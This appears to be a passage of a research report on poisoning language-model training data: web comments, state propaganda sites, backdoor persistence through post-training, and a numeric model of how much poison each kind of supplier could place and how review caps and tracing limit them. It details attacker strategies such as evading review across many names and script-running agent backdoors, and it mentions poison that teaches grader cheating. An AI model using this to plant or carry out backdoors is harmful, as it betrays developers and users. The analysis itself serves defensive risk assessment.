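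Researchers have since found a route that doesn't depend on Wikipedia. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied comments that an attacker leaves on other people's websites. They took pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies most of the text in open pretraining datasets, and replaced real comments with poison. They then ran the pages through the filters used for Dolma 3, the pretraining data for Olmo 3. The chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds is

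0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

The factors are the share of pages with comments, the share of comments that survive text extraction, and the share of those that pass the filters. To place 250 documents, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages, or only about 6,300 if they first picked out pages with comments. Both estimates assume that every site publishes the comment and leaves it up, which Graf and colleagues did not test on live sites.

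The 0.13 percent success rate for comments is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, which is 0.067 percent. Comments could therefore reach more of the dataset than editing every Wikipedia article would.

### Which web poison survives post-training

Zhang and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from Dolma, of which 0.1 percent (100 million tokens) was poison. They wrote the poison as conversations between a user and an assistant. They then trained the models with clean SFT and DPO, and counted an attack as persistent if it still had a measurable effect.

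| Attacker's goal | Trigger | Result after clean SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Produce gibberish | Yes | Persisted, on up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Reveal confidential text in the prompt | Yes | Persisted, most clearly in models above 1 billion parameters |
| Comply with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable effect on safety |
| Favour a product or a false fact | No | Persisted |

The gibberish attack still worked at a poisoning rate of 0.001 percent, or a million tokens. The harmful-request attack may have failed partly because the models were weak. They had trained on only about 5 percent of Dolma, and the trigger often made their answers incoherent. A more capable model might have learned the behaviour properly.

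Graf and colleagues found that planted preferences can fade during SFT. They pretrained models to favour one of two companies, such as Boeing over Airbus, and then ran clean SFT. At a 0.1 percent poison rate, pretraining raised the preference by about 19 percentage points in both the smallest model (65 million parameters) and the largest (1.3 billion). After SFT, 7.4 points remained in the smallest and 2.6 in the largest. Planted preferences lasted better in Zhang and colleagues' study, which used different SFT data, but neither study tested whether the data explains the difference.

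The strongest evidence of persistence comes from Hu and colleagues, who planted a backdoor that makes an agent download and run an attacker's script. The trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear in an honest user's request. They poisoned 0.1 percent of 100 billion tokens, then ran clean SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The final 4-billion-parameter model ran the script in at least one of 32 attempts on 92.7 percent of test prompts, compared with 51.9 percent for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 13.1 percent for the 0.6-billion-parameter model. Larger models kept more of this backdoor, the opposite of what Graf and colleagues found for preferences.

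The 92.7 percent came from ordinary prose, such as technical notes that stated the link between the path and the script as a fact, while sample conversations showing the behaviour gave only 3.2 percent. Hu and colleagues suggest that post-training teaches an agent how to use tools but doesn't correct its false beliefs about what a situation requires.

The attack also used roughly half a million documents, at the 0.1 percent rate. That is 200 times as many as the 2,500 documents used in a single training run with a different trigger, a rare string, which produced the behaviour on only 1.4 percent of prompts. The 250 documents that taught models to produce gibberish in Souly and colleagues' experiments are therefore a poor guide to how many a web attacker needs for more useful behaviour.

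### Websites that publish for AI systems

Someone is probably already trying to poison pretraining data through web text. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, has published up to 23,000 articles a day, according to an Institute for Strategic Dialogue count reported by Pulse-Z. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) believes the network almost certainly aims to influence language models. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports about 40,000 of the network's English pages in Common Crawl by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier.

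To see whether propaganda had reached a model, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model without post-training, the opening of an article from the Russian state broadcaster RT. The article made a false claim about biological laboratories in Ukraine, and the model completed it almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times.

The same test failed for a site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages. Pages from Glassbridge, a pro-China network, were mostly empty in the archive because the crawler doesn't run the scripts that load their text. Most of the Pravda network's articles couldn't be tested because they appeared after the model's training data ended in December 2023.

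The RT result shows that state propaganda got into a model's training data, but a model can recite an article without telling users that it is true. DFRLab's prediction that the Pravda pages will "almost certainly skew" future models goes beyond its evidence. Forty thousand pages would be about 0.002 percent of a typical crawl of two billion, before any filtering. The risk is greater in languages with little text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media's share of web text was highest in Uyghur, at 17.8 percent.

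Most other evidence about the Pravda network concerns web search. A chatbot that looks up pages while answering can repeat propaganda even if its training data is clean. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, gave four chatbots 13 prompts based on Kremlin claims and collected 416 answers. Only 5 percent supported the false claims, and 8 percent cited Pravda sites, mostly on obscure subjects with little reliable coverage.

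GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) gives a much higher figure, about 70 percent for each of two models, but GDI deliberately chose subjects that mainstream news barely covers. In *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) analysed 18,263 answers about Latvia's election. Answers in Russian cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states 34.6 percent of the time, against 4.0 percent in Latvian. Most of those citations were to openly state-run sources, and only 1 percent were to the Pravda network.

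Search and training can still affect each other. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found the network's sites among Wikipedia's sources, and developers train on Wikipedia. But none of these studies shows that Pravda articles changed a model's answers through training.

### The two settings compared

| | Web text for pretraining | Post-training data | Where the attacker has it easier |
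|---|---|---|---|
| Who can write | Anyone with a website or a comment box | Workers, vendors, dataset authors, chatbot users | Web |
| Identity and contract | Often anonymous, with no contract | Workers and vendors have contracts; users and uploaders need only an account | Web |
| Control over format | Free text, which software may cut or rewrite | Exact training format for people who write whole records | Post-training, but only for some suppliers |
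| Dataset size | Trillions of tokens | Thousands to millions of records | About equal if there is a trigger |
| Review per item | Almost entirely automatic | Automatic, with some human checks | Web |
| Training that follows | All of post-training | Only the later stages, if any | Post-training |
| Tracing the source | Address known, author often not | Worker or vendor known if the developer keeps records | Web |
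| Cost of retraining | The whole model | Only post-training | Web |

The Pravda network could publish on the web without anyone's permission, whereas a contractor has to be hired before contributing post-training data. But the contractor's work is much more likely to be used in training than a comment on a random website.

Chat format gives a post-training attacker only a limited advantage over a web attacker. Zhang and colleagues assumed that a web attacker would not know how the developer marks the user's and assistant's turns, so they copied the chat formats of five other models. Hu and colleagues avoided this problem by using ordinary prose. A rater who controls only a label also has less control over format than someone with a website.

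Zhang and colleagues say that developers often check proprietary alignment data by hand, which they can't do for web text. Scale AI's contractors were paid for spam, which suggests that such checks can be poor, but they are at least feasible. If a reviewer reads 1,000 random records from an SFT set of 24,500 that contains 90 poisoned ones, the chance of reading at least one poisoned record is about 98 percent. For 1,000 random pages from a billion web pages that include 250 poisoned ones, the chance is about 1 in 4,000.

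Developers can trace web text to a site and block that site. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes filtering Russian state propaganda out of pretraining data by source and topic. Blocking by site doesn't work against poisoned comments on a legitimate site, because they have the same address as the article above them. In post-training data, a record from a paid worker can carry the worker's ID, which lets developers trace it to one person. Some companies separate user ratings from accounts, so they can't trace those ratings in the same way.

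Further training has removed some backdoors in experiments, so DFRLab overstates the case when it calls a full retrain "the only fix" for poisoned pretraining data if tracing fails. However, the researchers in those experiments knew what they had planted. A developer who finds poison in post-training data can return to a saved copy of the pretrained model and repeat only the later stages. Assuming 1,000 tokens per record, one pass through Olmo 3 Instruct's SFT set would be about two billion tokens, compared with trillions for pretraining. Repeating reinforcement learning would add more computation because the model has to generate its answers again.

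### Whether smaller datasets are easier to poison

The smaller size of post-training datasets gives very little help to an attacker who wants to implant behaviour with a trigger, although people often assume otherwise. A hundred records are 0.4 percent of a 24,500-record SFT set and a negligible share of a pretraining corpus, but Souly and colleagues found that for such behaviour the count matters far more than the share at both stages.

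Their fine-tuning attacks did need fewer examples than their main pretraining attack, but they planted different behaviours, so the counts aren't directly comparable.

To make models comply with harmful requests, Zhang and colleagues put 100 million poisoned tokens into pretraining, and Sanderson and colleagues put a few dozen poisoned demonstrations into SFT. Both attacks failed when the last training stage used clean safety preference data. The SFT backdoor survived DPO only when the preference data was also poisoned.

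Position in training therefore explains the advantage of post-training better than size does, although coming later does not always help. The script-running backdoor survived every clean stage, and Lai and colleagues found that clean reinforcement learning made SFT poison much stronger. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) finds that a model's sensitivity to poison changes as pretraining progresses, so timing within a stage can matter too. Unlike a web attacker, an insider who arranges the post-training data can control when the model trains on the poison.

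*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that diluting poisoned fine-tuning data with clean data can strengthen the poison's effect. In one experiment, the poisoned examples showed a model cheating on a task after an instruction to care only about passing the grader, while the clean examples showed honest answers to similar tasks after an ordinary instruction. The contrast may help the model being trained learn when to cheat.

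Dataset size should matter more when there is no trigger, but even then the relevant measure is the amount of clean data on the same subject. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model that Graf and colleagues trained, a 0.001 percent poison rate raised the planted preference for one company over another by 11 points before SFT, and a 0.1 percent rate raised it by 19. The lower rate had such a large effect because few other web pages would have compared the two companies directly.

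### Instruction data in pretraining and chat logs on the web

Developers increasingly add a phase near the end of pretraining, called midtraining, that gives more weight to high-quality data. Some of this data looks like post-training data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that the effects of pretraining text about AI can persist through post-training. One of its tests used multiple-choice questions from a midtraining set alongside SFT data.

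Someone who uploads an instruction dataset could therefore end up poisoning midtraining instead of SFT. The poison would arrive late in training and in a suitable format, but it would still have to survive SFT and preference training. Hu and colleagues say nobody knows whether poison behaves differently in midtraining.

Chat logs also blur the boundary between pretraining and post-training data. People post conversations with chatbots on forums and in public datasets, where crawlers can collect them, so a developer may pretrain on demonstrations that nobody commissioned. Someone who edits a conversation before posting it can write both the user's messages and the chatbot's replies, which a user rating answers inside a chatbot can't do.

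Removing text that looks like a chat log would not block this attack. Graf and colleagues tested poison without speaker labels, and before SFT it shifted their largest model by 18.2 points, almost as much as the labelled version. After SFT, the unlabelled poison had no effect, while the labelled version still produced a shift of 2.6 points.

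## One pipeline worked through with numbers

Few developers publish enough about their suppliers for an outsider to calculate how much poisoned data each supplier could insert, but a hypothetical pipeline can still show which quantities matter. Suppose a developer trains an assistant on 100,000 demonstrations, then 200,000 comparisons, then a random 1 percent of its users' rated chats, and finally 20,000 reinforcement learning prompts.

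### The assumptions

Forty contractors write 500 demonstrations each. A vendor delivers another 20,000, written by 100 workers. Public datasets supply the remaining 60,000, including 10,000 from a single uploader. Forty raters make 5,000 comparisons each, writing a prompt and picking the better of two model answers every time. Twenty authors write 1,000 reinforcement learning prompts each. Users rate 5 million chats, so the 1 percent sample contains 50,000.

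Review removes one poisoned record in ten at random, and nobody investigates the rejected ones. Apart from the chats, the developer trains on everything that passes. Each attacker works alone, and later training doesn't weaken the poison's effect.

We assume that an attack succeeds once 200 poisoned records of any kind reach training. Hillel and colleagues used 200 poisoned ratings in their main experiments, and Guo and colleagues used 200 poisoned prompts in theirs. This threshold is probably too high for demonstrations, since a few dozen have often been enough, and too low for comparisons.

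### What each attacker could place

The formula k = n × p × s × q gives these results. The user's figures are based on the assumption that 38 accounts each rate 20 answers a day for 30 days.

| Attacker | Items supplied (n) | Share poisoned (p) | Share sampled (s) | Share passing review (q) | Records placed (k) | Share to poison for 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator who writes demonstrations | 500 | 50% | 100% | 90% | 225 | 44% |
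| Rater | 5,000 | 10% | 100% | 90% | 450 | 4.4% |
| Engineer at the vendor | 20,000 | 2% | 100% | 90% | 360 | 1.1% |
| Uploader | 10,000 | 2% | 100% | 90% | 180 | 2.2% |
| User with 38 accounts | 22,800 | 100% | 1% | 90% | 205 | 97% |
| Author of reinforcement learning prompts | 1,000 | 25% | 100% | 90% | 225 | 22% |
| Insider who edits the final demonstration file | 100,000 | 0.2% | 100% | 100% | 200 | 0.2% |

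The number of records placed depends heavily on p, which the attacker chooses. The uploader falls 20 records short, but could place 207 by poisoning 2.3 percent of the dataset instead of 2 percent. The last column is therefore a better comparison. The annotator has to poison nearly half of their work, the vendor's engineer has to alter one record in 90, and the insider has to make one edit to one file.

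These counts are also averages. About 22,200 rated chats would place 200 records on average, but because sampling is random, the user would fall short about half the time. For a 95 percent chance of placing at least 200, the user needs about 25,000 chats.

### Changing one assumption at a time

Each row of the next table changes one assumption and leaves the others as they were. None of these changes affects the insider, who edits the file after the last review.

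| Change | Annotator | Rater | Vendor's engineer | Uploader | User, 38 accounts | Prompt author |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 225 | 450 | 360 | 180 | 205 | 225 |
| Review passes only half of the poison | 125 | 250 | 200 | 100 | 114 | 125 |
| Two rejections delete everything under that name | 0 | 0 | 350 | 0 | 180 | 0 |
| Developer samples 10% of rated chats | 225 | 450 | 360 | 180 | 2,052 | 225 |
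| Developer samples 0.1% of rated chats | 225 | 450 | 360 | 180 | 21 | 225 |
| Developer takes at most 200 records per name | 90 | 18 | 360 | 4 | 205 | 45 |

Stricter review lowers every outsider's count by the same proportion, so their order stays the same, but investigating rejections changes it completely. With a 90 percent pass rate, reviewers still reject 25 of the annotator's poisoned demonstrations, and somebody would probably notice that they all came from one person. If the developer deletes all of a person's work after two rejections, the annotator almost certainly loses everything. Submitting less poison wouldn't help much, because even with the best choice, about 16 poisoned demonstrations, only eight would survive on average.

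The vendor's engineer spreads 400 edits over 100 workers' names, so most workers have at most one rejection. The user's accounts average fewer than one rejection each. This rule works best against people who submit everything under one name. The developer could treat the whole vendor as a single source, but it would then have to discard a fifth of its demonstrations because of two bad records. If the developer has separated ratings from accounts for privacy, it can't apply the rule to users.

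A cap on contributions has a similar effect. The cap of 200 records per name stops any attacker with only one name, because poisoning all 200 places only 180. However, the developer would need 1,000 raters instead of 40, and at least 300 public datasets from different uploaders. The cap does not affect the engineer or the user with 38 accounts, since no single name in their attacks exceeds it.

The sampling rate for chats affects only how many records the user places. The user places more than any other outsider at a rate of 10 percent and the fewest at 0.1 percent.

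Suppose instead that the attack needs 2,000 records. The annotator can't supply that many, because 500 demonstrations with a 90 percent pass rate give at most 450. The prompt author can supply at most 900. The rater would have to poison 44 percent of their comparisons, the uploader 22 percent of the dataset and the engineer 11 percent of the batch. The insider still needs only one edit. Needing more records therefore hinders attackers who write records one at a time more than those who control large files.

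Needing fewer poisoned records helps the annotator most. If ten were enough, as in some of Sun and colleagues' small fine-tuning runs, the annotator would need to poison only about 12 of 500 demonstrations, which reviewers could easily attribute to carelessness.

Both figures are plausible because the required count varies between models. Li and colleagues ran various attacks under the same conditions and found that success depended heavily on the model. One method of carrying a backdoor from one language to another had worked nearly perfectly on larger models in earlier work, but it failed completely on models with 1 to 4 billion parameters.

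### When a later stage is clean

Clean training at a later stage can make an attacker's records useless. Suppose the attacker wants the model to comply with harmful requests, and the 200,000 comparisons include many clean ones on that subject. In tests by Sanderson and colleagues, training on clean comparisons left no measurable backdoor, even after 180 poisoned demonstrations. The annotator, the uploader and the vendor's engineer might then achieve nothing, although the engineer places more records than the user or the prompt author. The user and the prompt author now have the advantage because their data enters training after the comparisons.

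Someone who both writes demonstrations and judges comparisons could avoid this problem by poisoning both. In Sanderson and colleagues' smallest model, the combined attack also took effect after fewer training steps than poisoning the comparisons alone, so stopping preference training early would be a weaker defence against it.

The order changes again if the attacker wants something that safety comparisons don't cover, such as insecure code. The demonstrations would then probably keep much of their effect, which would put the engineer back ahead of the user. A developer therefore has to decide which attack it is worried about before it can rank its suppliers by risk.

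### The actors compared

This table lists attackers from the highest possible count to the lowest, assuming each attacker poisons everything they supply.

| Actor | Fields controlled | Achievable count | Suited goals | Chance of being traced | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | Any field in any file | 200 in one edit; at most the whole file | Anything, including hidden loyalties | High with tamper-proof logs, otherwise low | Strong that such edits work; one alleged case of sabotage, without poisoning |
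| Vendor's engineer | Whole records by many workers | 360; at most 18,000 | Backdoors, broad promotion | Low unless the vendor logs each worker's original submission | Strong for the effect of the records; one known breach, with no reported tampering |
| Uploader | Whole records | 180; at most 9,000 | Backdoors, slant on neglected subjects | Medium: the account is public but may be anonymous | Strong in experiments; no known case |
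| Rater | Prompt and label | 450; at most 4,500 | Slanting close decisions; a backdoor if 450 is enough | Medium: a label can pass for an honest opinion | Moderate; most tests needed more records |
| Prompt author | Prompt and answer key | 225; at most 900 | Backdoors | High if the developer keeps authors' names | Moderate; one main study, on several small models |
| Annotator | Whole records | 225; at most 450 | Backdoors, insecure code | High if records carry a worker's ID | Strong for the effect of the records; no known case |
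| Chatbot user | Prompt and rating | 205 with 38 accounts; about 5 with one | Insecure code, claims on obscure subjects | Low if ratings are separate from accounts | Moderate for code, weak for facts |

Finding out who supplied a record doesn't prove who poisoned it. Even if someone finds a backdoor in a developer's published training data, it is hard to prove that the developer planted it, because another party could have poisoned the data before the developer collected it (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026, *Can Open Be Too Open?*). Similarly, an uploader who merged other people's datasets can blame those datasets, and a vendor can blame its workers.

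Publishing the data wouldn't necessarily expose an insider either. Training a large model twice on the same data usually gives different weights, so outsiders can't easily confirm that a published file is the one the developer used. Zingg and colleagues describe methods for proving that it is, but current versions are too expensive, too unreliable or limited to small models.

### Opportunity and likelihood

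The rows are ordered by what each actor could do, which is a poor guide to who is likely to try, partly because the groups differ so much in size. Suppose 20 employees can edit the final file and a million users rate chats. If each employee were 10,000 times as likely as each user to attempt an attack, users would still make five attempts for every one by an employee. Most of the users' attempts would fail, but a developer that prepared only for insiders would be unprepared for most of the attackers.

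Attackers also differ in their motives and in how much they risk. A marketer has little use for a secret backdoor, and an employee has far more to lose than a user. A state might pay someone to take a job at a vendor, although Souly and colleagues note that researchers have studied the infiltration of contractors less than the poisoning of web pages.

Past incidents would normally help with such estimates, but companies have little reason to publicise attacks on their training data and may not notice a successful backdoor. The lack of known cases in the table is therefore only weak evidence that an attack is unlikely.

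### The MITRE and NIST categories

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, sorts attacks by technique instead of by who carries them out. Its entry for training data poisoning covers altered labels, annotations and feedback, so it fits all seven actors. Other entries apply to only some of them. One covers data suppliers, including outside labelling services, which fits the annotator, the rater and the vendor. Another covers publishing poisoned datasets, and a third covers stolen accounts, which an intruder could use to get an insider's access. A fourth covers building a good reputation with harmless releases first, a sensible strategy for an uploader.

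MITRE rates how well established each technique is. It gives training data poisoning its highest rating, "Realized", which is for techniques that attackers have used in real incidents, and gives publishing poisoned datasets the middle rating, "Demonstrated". But the entry for training data poisoning covers every kind of AI, including image classifiers, so its rating doesn't show that anyone has poisoned a chatbot's post-training data.

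NIST sorts attacks by the attacker's goals and capabilities. For generative AI, it lists four capabilities: control of training data, control of the model, control of material the model reads while running, and the ability to send it queries. All seven actors have the first, so this list barely distinguishes them. NIST's separate list for predictive AI includes "label limit", for attackers who can write examples but not choose their labels. It has no name for the opposite restriction, where a rater can judge finished pairs but not write them.

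NIST's categories of attacker goals are more useful for the invented pipeline. Making the model produce gibberish is an availability breakdown, making it promote a product is an integrity violation, and making it comply with harmful requests is misuse enablement. Clean safety comparisons mainly protect against misuse enablement, so a developer could use these categories to check which goals its later training doesn't protect against.

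*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) comes closer to sorting by actor, because it separates people who can influence training data from insiders and matches each group with defences. But it puts annotators, uploaders and people who poison web pages in a single group, and it doesn't list poisoning among the typical attacks by insiders. One defence it recommends against the data group is dataset signing. Like a hash of the finished file, a signature would miss the annotator's 225 demonstrations and any edits the engineer made before the vendor signed.
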